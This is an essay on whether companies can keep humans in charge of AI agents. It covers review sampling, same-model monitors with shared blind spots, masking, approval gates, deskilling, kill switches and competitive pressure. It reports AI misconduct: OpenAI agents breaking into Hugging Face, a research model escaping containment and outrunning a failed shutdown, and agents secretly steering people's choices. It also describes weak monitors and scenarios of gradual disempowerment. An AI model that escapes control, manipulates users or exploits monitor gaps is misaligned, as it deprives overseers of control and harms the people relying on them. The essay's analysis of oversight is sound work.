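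Review is easier at most companies because they produce far less. If a furniture maker's agents handle 2,000 complaints a week and a manager reads 50 at random, she sees one in 40. She can still catch a fault that occurs once a week, but it would take her about 40 weeks on average.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting errors to test the whole review process, both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American clinical laboratories already face a similar test, in which they must analyze samples whose correct results only the examiners know. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its summarizing and human review steps. Apollo would gain business if governments required more testing, but the gap it describes is evident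 in the companies' own documents. The omission is odd because people who review flagged work all week can become inattentive.

Human reviewers can also run out of time. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review, a team that reviews 50 a week would take almost two years to finish. A company would bring in more reviewers in an emergency, but they would have to learn quickly what to look for. Even when review starts promptly, the response can be slow. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

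### A manager with the same blind spots

A second AI agent can be a poor supervisor even when it has time to review everything. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company and Andon Labs gave Claudius, the agent that ran the lunchroom shop, an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

Discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it refused more than 100, which implies over 800 approvals. Most of the requests might have been reasonable, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Cash was too lenient. Stronger evidence is that refunds tripled and store credits doubled, because these cost the shop the full price of an item, while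 a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash's management.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Cash's approval had made the deal look more carefully checked, but Cash had missed the same legal problem as Claudius.

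Required procedures helped more than the manager, Cash, did. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. The prices it quoted were higher and the delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. The procedure probably worked better because it brought in outside facts, such as what suppliers were charging, while Cash was often reconsidering what Claudius had told it. A separate agent that made only custom merchandise also did well, which Anthropic credits partly to the clear division of work.

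Project Vend was an informal experiment. Anthropic also gave the shop newer models and better tools, and the employees grew tired of haggling, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The models date from 2025, and a current one might well know about the onion law. But two copies of the same model would probably still tend to overlook the same things.

Adding more layers of AI review won't fix this, just as a second adviser adds little if they read the same material as the first. If each layer misses 10 percent of faults, and half of those are faults that the underlying model cannot recognize, even ten layers will let through 5 percent of all faults. A company could then show its board a diagram of ten checks that work little better than two.

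For the laboratories, the worst shared fault would be misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that the developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company is "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is unknown and present throughout the model's behavior. In the second case, a monitor based on the same model might have the same problem. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which could find mistakes in the argument but cannot count as independent evidence about Claude.

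METR's October 2026 review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), found Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the published evidence suggested. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

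The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitors itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions. Their reasoning is more worrying than their verdict for anyone relying on the monitoring, because protection that comes from an agent's limits shrinks as the agent improves, even if nobody weakens the safeguards.

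### How corrections hide an agent's mistakes

Review can also mislead a company when it works. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives the name "masking" to what happens when a company judges an agent by its work after someone has corrected it. Suppose an agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the errors. The share of finished work that is right is then

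0.667 + (0.333 × 0.70) = 0.90.

Someone who sees only the reviewed work will think the agent is right 90 percent of the time, which overstates its competence by 35 percent. Satisfied with the results, the company might decide that the reviewer is no longer worth the salary. Without the reviewer, the error rate would rise from 10 to 33 percent.

Masking also makes it harder to notice when an agent gets worse. If the agent's own accuracy fell from 67 to 50 percent, the accuracy of the finished work would fall only from 90 to 85 percent. Managers might blame such a small drop on a bad month.

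The remedy is to keep the agent's first attempts and score them separately from the corrected work. Azevedo argues that only this score should decide how much authority the agent gets. At Andon Market, someone who saw only the final dismissal might have credited Luna with a judgment that the lab's staff had largely prompted. A board could make the same mistake if division heads quietly repair the agents' plans before the board sees them. The company might then cut the division heads because the plans look good.

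Azevedo also calculates how much review a company needs. If an agent is right 55 percent of the time and a reviewer catches 65 percent of the errors in whatever they read, the reviewer must read at least 85 percent of the work to raise the accuracy of the work to 80 percent. This assumes that the reviewer can't tell in advance which pieces are likely wrong. A good monitor would reduce the reading, which is a strong argument for having one. The figures are illustrations from a mathematical model and simulations, but masking itself requires only that someone fixes the work before anyone measures it.

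### Holding a few gates

People may not need to read most of the work if they control the points at which it takes effect. The AI laboratories still work partly this way. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people set the broad research directions and make the main go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. Senior staff and committees make these decisions. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played."

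It is less clear which decisions people will keep. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for some decisions, but it hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues expect the laboratories to hand over the remaining decisions too, and cite companies that expect AI to develop its own successors without people by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for, but is not inevitable.

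The most detailed account of how gates work in practice comes from a much smaller organization. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where a coding agent wrote the scheduling, payroll and note-taking software. The woman in charge had no formal training in software engineering and could not have checked the code line by line. She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's plan. A separate agent reviewed the code, and she then tried the feature in a private test version.

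Nothing went into the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data. She also decided which of their suggested lessons they would carry into later sessions, so their working rules could not change without her.

The gates did not make the automated checks behind them reliable. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. For example, a company that planned 100 supplier audits but completed only 70, of which 69 passed, could report a 99 percent pass rate. In the most damaging incident, a monitor flagged a long but legitimate task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

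In response, the operator had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the checks would catch them. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside sets of security concerns and rules, and found that hers covered 69 of the 84 items. They don't claim that this made the software secure, or that her method produced fewer defects than another would have. They studied only one case, and the operator had helped design the system she was describing. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. For difficult decisions, though, she could ask models from several companies separately.

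The case supports the limited claim that someone who cannot read the work can still decide what goes live, as long as she can see the result for herself. The checks failed mostly in backups, audits and automatic repairs, where she could not see the result.

### Whether gates work for strategy

Boards have long relied on approval gates, such as the vote Delaware law requires directors to take on mergers. A company that considers four acquisitions a year can spend days on each. In that respect, gates suit strategy better than software, where an agent may propose dozens of changes in an afternoon.

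Seeing the result of a strategy in advance is harder. The healthcare operator could try a new page before it went live, but a furniture maker can't try out a merger. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that a company can delegate a task with little trust if the result is easy to verify, while open-ended work requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labor-intensive oversight. A company can partly test some strategies. The furniture maker could sell cheap tables in two towns for six months before it converts the factory. For a merger or a large loan, the board has to judge by reports, as the operator did with her backups.

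Human approval may also add little judgment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 trial, published by Anthropic, in which agents were secretly instructed to favor a particular option. The people working with them chose that option 86 percent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agents' influence is uncertain, but the result is a poor sign for an approval step that depends on a person's independent view. They suggest planting errors here too, by submitting deliberately flawed proposals. A board that sees four acquisitions a year would need mock cases, and each would take days of the directors' time.

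A final vote also comes late, after agents have chosen which options to develop and perhaps after other decisions have made one of them hard to refuse. The healthcare operator approved the plan before the agent wrote any code. A board could do the same by settling the goal and asking for at least two serious options before agents develop any of them. This takes more of the directors' time, but they could still change course easily at that point.

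After the vote, the decision passes through a chain of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent will usually carry out any instruction that doesn't break a clear rule, even if the instruction makes little sense in context. A board might approve "a focus on profitable customers." Without disobeying, one agent could turn this into a minimum order size, and another could close the accounts of small shops that have bought from the company for 30 years. The paper recommends designing agents to question ambiguous instructions or ask a person to confirm them, which would add checks where a misunderstanding is most likely.

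Approval gates are weakest against strategic changes that nobody proposes, such as small price cuts that gradually move a company downmarket. If the furniture maker's board must approve any single price change above 1 percent, a pricing agent can lower quotes by a quarter of a percent each month without the board's approval, and prices will fall by almost 6 percent in two years.

A limit on the total change would catch this. If the board had to approve any move of more than 3 percent from the prices it last agreed, the change would come to it for approval after 13 months. The company would need to calculate the change from its invoices, so that an error in the agent's summary could not hide it. The board would also have to know in advance which slow changes matter. Directors might set a limit on prices but not think to set one on the share of sales that goes to small shops.

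## Whether a company can take decisions back

If the furniture maker's board noticed its prices drifting down after 13 months, it could restore the old prices and switch off the pricing agent. Someone would then have to take over pricing right away. If nobody at the company still knew how to set prices, the board might do better to leave the agent running, even though it had the authority to stop it.

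The value of a board's right to stop its AI agents depends on how well the company can run without them. Suppose the agents' work earns the company $100,000 a day, and repairing or replacing a faulty agent takes 30 days. If people can do 80 percent of the work in the meantime, stopping the agents costs about $600,000. If they can do only 10 percent, it costs about $2.7 million, and the board should tolerate any fault that would do less damage than that. The board has the same legal powers in both cases, but the company's ability to run without its agents can shrink for years without anyone voting on it, as people lose skills, leave, or come to rely on one supplier.

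### Skill loss

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors who had become used to AI did worse without it.

In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centers that had just introduced such a system. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage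 points.

The review's main objection is that the examinations were not randomized. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the season or a longer trend could also have lowered the rate.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Six of the doctors finished with a lower rate than they started with, five had a higher one, and two stayed about the same.

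This study does not rule out a real loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be close to the Polish result. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

The two studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. A company that switches off a faulty agent needs the skill immediately, so its position is closer to that of the Polish doctors. Even a dip in skill that disappeared after 50 examinations, which would hardly show in the Norwegian averages, could matter to a company because 50 bad purchasing decisions could be expensive.

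AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors whose initial training included AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors. A randomized experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, published for Anthropic in early 2026, found the opposite among 52 programmers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those who worked by hand, and were not significantly faster. The programmers with AI had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, which could matter more to a company that expects today's juniors to replace its experienced staff.

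The evidence on managers is thinner. In the experiment with Nvidia forecasts, ChatGPT worsened managers' predictions of the share price, but they were tested while they had the chatbot, so the results can't show how they would do once they lost it. Managers might well lose more skill than doctors do, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves, while a purchasing manager whose agent negotiates with suppliers may stop negotiating altogether. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice.

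### Staff who have left

Some companies have already reversed job cuts they made because of AI. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted it still needed the jobs, and let the 45 people keep them.

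The Swedish payments company Klarna took longer to change course. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had largely stopped hiring. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that putting too much weight on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the AI assistant.

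The cost of these reversals is hard to establish because company accounts rarely list lost customers, or the time new recruits need to learn the job, as separate items. Commonwealth Bank probably lost little money, because it reversed its decision within about a month and could offer the jobs to the same people. Both companies were also hiring for work that many people know how to do. A furniture maker that dismissed its timber buyer would find it harder to replace someone who remembered which sawmill delivered wet wood in 2019 and which owner would extend credit in a bad year.

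A company can lose such knowledge even if it records everything its agents do. In the simulated software company, the agent kept its experience in a notes file written for its own use, and a human successor would inherit only what the agent had written down. Skyfall's Steve has reorganized the agents that work under it, so an owner who removed Steve would have to run that arrangement or dismantle it. Before dismissing anyone, a company could ask them to write down the exceptions they make to the official rules, which a successor could otherwise learn only by making mistakes.

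### Dependence on a supplier

Most companies rent the models behind their agents from a supplier, which can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf was a programming-software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, and its chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. It could find capacity elsewhere only because other providers also sold access to Claude.

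Suppliers can also run short of computing power. OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for its Astra models was straining its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Existing subscribers kept their service, so the freeze would have done most harm to a user who planned to sign up with OpenAI only after another supplier failed.

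Even a model upgrade can take a decision away from a company's owner. In the simulated software company, the best run with Claude Opus 4.8 earned far more than the best run with Opus 4.7 but ended with no customers. If a supplier replaced Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, the company's strategy would change without the owner choosing the new one. The company would also still have instructions and tests written for the old model.

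A company can protect itself against a model being withdrawn by downloading an open model and running it on computers it controls. It would have to pay for the hardware and people to maintain the system, and would probably give up some performance.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's losses in 2012, before companies used AI agents, show how much depends on being able to stop an automated system. Knight was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router began sending orders that nobody had placed. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the router, and the positions built up in that time lost the company more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

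*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter had stopped the code once a customer's order was filled. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the old code.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old code began sending orders to the market without limit. The router made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

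Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The limit could not stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

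Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies, but the router had nothing similar.

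Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate on the company's controls that the regulator required, after eight senior employees had signed their own. The chief executive didn't notice that the wording was wrong, and none of the company's reviews had covered a possible malfunction of the router itself. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

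Stopping the router also did not cancel the trades. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a reviewer who looked at any one of them would have seen nothing dangerous. A long series of small actions can commit a company to something it cannot undo, which makes Anthropic's finding that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible less reassuring.

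### Zillow's decision to close

Zillow, an American property website, had more time. It relied on an algorithm to forecast house prices for a business that bought, repaired and resold homes. Zillow Group (2021) announced in November that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Chief executive Rich Barton said that prices had proved far less predictable than expected, and that expanding the business would bring "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility."

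The segment that included home buying lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow Group's annual report (*Form 10-K*). Most of the loss came from running the business rather than closing it. Zillow reduced the value of its homes by $407.9 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. The segment had already lost $539.4 million in the nine months before Zillow announced the closure. Restructuring cost $72.2 million, including $60.8 million for departing employees and $10 million for ending contracts.

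Zillow could not stop buying homes immediately because it had already signed contracts for more. When it announced the closure, it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it would still be buying that quarter. It also lacked the capacity to renovate and resell homes as quickly as planned. GeekWire reports that the write-downs came to $160 million less than the midpoint of Zillow's estimate, because homes sold for more than expected. An executive who stops an automated system may need months to deal with its past decisions, and the result may depend on luck.

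Several things made it easier for Zillow to stop buying homes. Its website and advertising business earned $544.6 million before tax in 2021, and the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it decided to stop. It had also paused buying in the first half of 2020 because of the pandemic. Pausing added $5.5 million to that year's sales and marketing costs. A company that used agents throughout its main business would have no separate income to fall back on.

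Barton and his colleagues knew what the system was losing, judged that it wouldn't improve enough, and closed the business before it ruined the company. Barton might have been wrong to close it, since the homes sold for more than Zillow had feared, but he had time to make that judgment, which Knight's executives never had. An AI agent can put a company in either position, since a bad supply contract may take a year to do serious damage, while a pricing error could reach thousands of customers within hours.

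### How OpenAI stops its models

OpenAI has repeatedly interrupted its own work with AI in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one case, in which employees trying a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access, wrote new tests, gave users more control, and then allowed limited use again.

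In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each run before deciding whether to restart it. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the behavior that might require such a pause. A company that pauses therefore cannot count on its rivals to do the same.

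Under another rule OpenAI introduced, if its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. At Knight, the first of the 97 emails arrived at about 8:01 and the market opened at 9:30. If Knight had had a similar rule and treated the emails as serious alerts, it would have stopped the router almost an hour before the router could do any harm.

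The rule did not guarantee a quick stop. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot, and it kept running for two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed and that someone eventually stopped the run by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume after confirming that its fixes worked and testing further, but to abandon the training of the model involved and start a new run.

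OpenAI has since described a central system for halting research work. Its *Control Room* states that the system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. Stopping the models by default protects against the kind of failure that occurred in September, in which a broken switch leaves them running.

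The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop. Before that, OpenAI's targets from August allow up to 30 minutes for the monitoring system to issue an alert and another 30 for the teams to rule out a false alarm. At the rate Knight was losing money, a company would lose about $6 million in 35 seconds, but Knight's whole disaster lasted less than an hour. For a company whose agents act that quickly, a faster switch would help less than a limit that stops the agent automatically, such as a cap on how much it can spend in ten minutes.

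OpenAI reports that these pauses caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. But the pauses mostly interrupted research, which can wait. A furniture maker whose agents take orders and pay suppliers would need people to do that work while it paused the agents to investigate, and OpenAI's experience provides little evidence of how well those people would manage.

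### Drills, retained staff and second suppliers

A company can find out how well it would run without its agents by switching them off for a day when nothing is wrong. For the furniture maker, a day without agents costs $20,000 if people can still do 80 percent of the work, and $50,000 if they can do only half. Suppose four such drills a year keep people at 80 percent when they would otherwise slip to half, and the company has a one in ten chance each year of having to run without agents for 30 days. The drills would cost $80,000 a year. They would save $900,000 in a real 30-day stop, or an average of $90,000 a year.

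The drills are worth barely more than they cost, so a company looking for savings could easily drop them. A company that waits until its people can do only half the work pays more than twice as much for its first drill as one that starts early, and may decide against holding it for that reason.

Evidence that drills work is mostly indirect. Zillow's pause in 2020 may have made its later closure easier, though nothing in its accounts proves this. Drills can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its recovery plan, and one trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but didn't check whether other systems could send wrong orders, so it learned little that might have helped ten months later. A company could limit the risk by starting with one shop or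 product, and could learn more by having someone other than the agents' usual operators record what went wrong.

Keeping experienced staff costs more. Five timber buyers at $100,000 each would cost half a million dollars a year, over five times what the drills save on average, which would be hard to justify as insurance alone. But the buyers could also handle a tenth of the purchases, chosen at random, without AI. This would keep them in practice and give the board an independent price to compare with the agents' results. The unassisted work matters because the Polish study suggests that working alongside AI may not be enough to preserve their skill.

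A cheaper option is to delay dismissals. If the furniture maker kept its buyers for a year after the agents took over, it would see how the agents handled every season before it lost the people who could take over from them. Commonwealth Bank could correct its mistake easily because it noticed the problem within weeks. Some faults take longer to appear, and a year's wages for a few people may cost less than finding and training their successors.

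A second supplier would have helped Windsurf, and it would help a company whose only supplier changed a model for the worse. The company has to pay to connect and test the second system, and should keep giving it some real work, because an account that nobody has used for two years may not work when it is needed. The two systems will also make different choices, so customers might notice a change in prices or policy when the company switches. A second supplier would not help a board that wanted to stop using agents for pricing, because it would only provide another agent.

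## Whether competition lets executives keep people in charge

Drills, spare staff, second suppliers and people who read agents' work all cost money, and so does waiting two weeks for directors to vote. A company that pays for these safeguards may have to compete with one that doesn't. An executive who wants to keep them all might still drop them one by one because a rival sells the same product for less.

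### How careful companies could lose

Kulveit and colleagues base much of their account of gradual disempowerment on competitive pressure. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would put companies with strict human oversight at "a significant competitive disadvantage."

Other pressures in this account work more slowly. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors have reason to prefer companies that need few people. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but have few such duties for AI. And companies may stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, which would leave fewer people able to do those jobs and make the switch to AI more likely.

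Anthropic's hiring is consistent with that last prediction. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of its new technical hires, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of a company report. The company may simply have needed experienced people. But if other employers do the same, fewer people in ten years will have learned enough to check an agent's work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how competitive pressure to use AI could reinforce itself. In this scenario, AI starts with emails and administrative work, then runs projects, and eventually manages whole departments and supply chains. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a company needs more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills to take the work back, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. Companies take each step to save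 time or money, without anyone deciding to give up authority.

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a more extreme version, the "production web." In his story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, power and manufacturing, until together they can operate without anyone outside the group. By the time people realize that these companies are pursuing production at humanity's expense, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. No single AI system in the story needs to plan this outcome.

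All three accounts assume that oversight is expensive, that markets reward companies for dropping it, and that nobody changes the rules for all companies at once. Each assumption may be true only in some industries.

### Six times faster without review

Suppose a project takes 95 hours of work and 5 hours of human review. Skipping the review saves 5 percent of the time, which few companies would consider worth the risk. If agents cut the work to one hour, the review still takes five hours and becomes the main thing slowing the company down. A company that drops the review then finishes in one hour instead of six.

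| Hours of work | Hours including 5 of review | Review's share of the time | Speed gained by dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 100 | 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20 | 25 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 6 | 83% | 6 times |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 98% | 51 times |

Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that the part of a process nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can go. Pistillo and colleagues apply it to AI laboratories and conclude that the disadvantage of holding back on automation grows with every step. They think this disadvantage is greatest where an early lead could become permanent, as some laboratories expect in AI development.

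Even a partial cut to review is tempting. Halving the review would shorten the project from 6 hours to 3.5, while agents that worked ten times faster would shorten it only to 5.1. A manager who has to deliver sooner will therefore save more time by trimming the review than by buying faster agents.

The sixfold figure applies only to the time one project takes. Agents can start the next project while a person reviews the last, so the company can finish more projects by hiring more reviewers. Each review takes five hours, so one reviewer working a 40-hour week can check eight projects, and a company that wants to finish 48 a week can hire six reviewers. At $100 an hour, each review costs $500.

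Customers might barely notice $500 for human review on a project that used to cost $10,000. But if competition drives the price down toward the cost of running the agents, the review could become most of what customers pay for. A company that keeps the review is therefore safest while its rivals still charge close to the old price.

### Agents that wait for people

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) find that human attention limits what the company's agents can produce. By August, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need to spend half their working week reading everything their agents wrote.

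As Pistillo and colleagues quote the report, Claude sessions spend "around 80%" of their time waiting for human input. Without that waiting, a session would take a fifth as long, which is close to the result of the simple calculation. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the 80 percent as a share of the delays in sessions, which would be a weaker finding.

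The time an agent spends waiting for a person is separate from the time that person spends on review. An agent that asks a question at 6 p.m. and gets an answer at 9 the next morning has waited 15 hours, even if the answer took only two minutes. People who run several agents also leave some waiting while they deal with others. Anthropic could remove much of this delay by scheduling work better, without giving up any control.

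A company may not need to keep its agents busy. Hochstein (2026), who writes about complex systems, points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the report never discusses whether doing so matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, whereas an agent waiting for an answer costs very little.

Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. According to the Korean summary, this "meta-work," such as building tools that show what the agents are doing, rose from 10 to 22 percent of their work. Competition has not stopped people at one of the fastest-moving AI companies from paying attention to agents, though each agent may get less attention because there are many more of them. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

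### The cost of mistakes

The speed calculation assumes that reviewed and unreviewed projects are equally good. Suppose instead that review catches 80 percent of serious errors, and that each project earns $1,000 before the cost of errors. Suppose also that the company can sell everything it finishes, and ignore wages. The company then earns more without review unless errors would cost an average of more than $862 per unreviewed project. If one project in 100 contains a serious error, that error would have to cost about $86,000 to make review worthwhile.

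When the work took 95 hours, the same error needed to cost only about $6,200 to justify review. With faster agents, a profit-seeking company would therefore tolerate about 14 times as much damage from an error, even though the agents make no more mistakes per project than people did. The company that drops review also lets through 30 times as many serious errors in the same number of hours, because it finishes six times as many projects and catches none of their errors.

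This reasoning fails if one error can ruin the company. Suppose such an error occurs in one of every 10,000 unreviewed projects. A company that works 2,000 hours a year without review would finish 2,000 projects a year and last five years on average. With review, it would finish 333 projects a year and last about 150 years.

The benefits of caution may still come too late. If 20 companies dropped review on these terms, about seven would survive the first five years. The careful company would almost certainly survive too, but it would have spent those years competing against rivals six times faster. Its directors could also conclude from the seven survivors that review was unnecessary, because the 13 failed companies would no longer be around for comparison.

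Companies can also replace human review with automated review. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude now reviews proposed changes to the company's code before they take effect. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers missed and that later caused failures of the Claude website. If an automated reviewer catches half of all errors within minutes, a person who spends five hours on the same project has only half as many left to find. The person is then mainly useful for finding errors the agents can't recognize. Those errors are the hardest to count, so the cost of looking for them is the hardest to justify in a budget.

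### Liability, reputation and slow industries

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to keep people reviewing its agents' work, but only up to the amount it can pay. If a company has $1 million in assets, its owners lose no more from an error that does $50 million of harm than from one that does $1 million. An insurer could correct some of this by charging more to companies that don't review their agents' work, if it could check whether they do.

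Legal requirements work better when they apply to every competitor. The law requires all large listed companies to pay for outside audits, so none loses business to a rival that skipped its audit. A rule requiring every lender to have a person check refused loan applications would slow them all down, but it would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Foreign lenders not bound by the rule could still undercut them.

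Customers may also care who is in charge. Sandle (2026), in *Who should lead in the age of AI?*, expects people to accept AI that improves decisions, but suggests that the damage to a company's reputation from replacing human executives entirely could outweigh the gains. This is a commentator's judgment, and customers seldom know how a company makes decisions. They are more likely to find out when something goes wrong, or when an AI manager fires someone and newspapers report it.

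Fast decisions matter less where other parts of the business are slow. If the furniture maker needs a year to convert a factory, a three-week board review adds only about 6 percent to the time. If the company is waiting for oak to dry, it gains nothing by choosing next spring's designs five hours sooner. By Amdahl's law, skipping the board's review would save little time in these cases, because the review is a small part of the whole process.

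Competition should therefore put much more pressure on oversight of pricing, advertising and software than on votes about mergers and factories. This is somewhat reassuring for directors, since the large, slow decisions are the ones they most need to keep. But small pricing decisions can still add up to a change of strategy. And if robots could convert the factory in three weeks, the board's review would take half the total time, so the pressure to shorten it would grow.

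### Whether companies that delegate more do better

If the competition argument is right, companies will gain by giving agents more authority. To test this, researchers would need to compare similar companies that use the same agents but keep different amounts of human oversight. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

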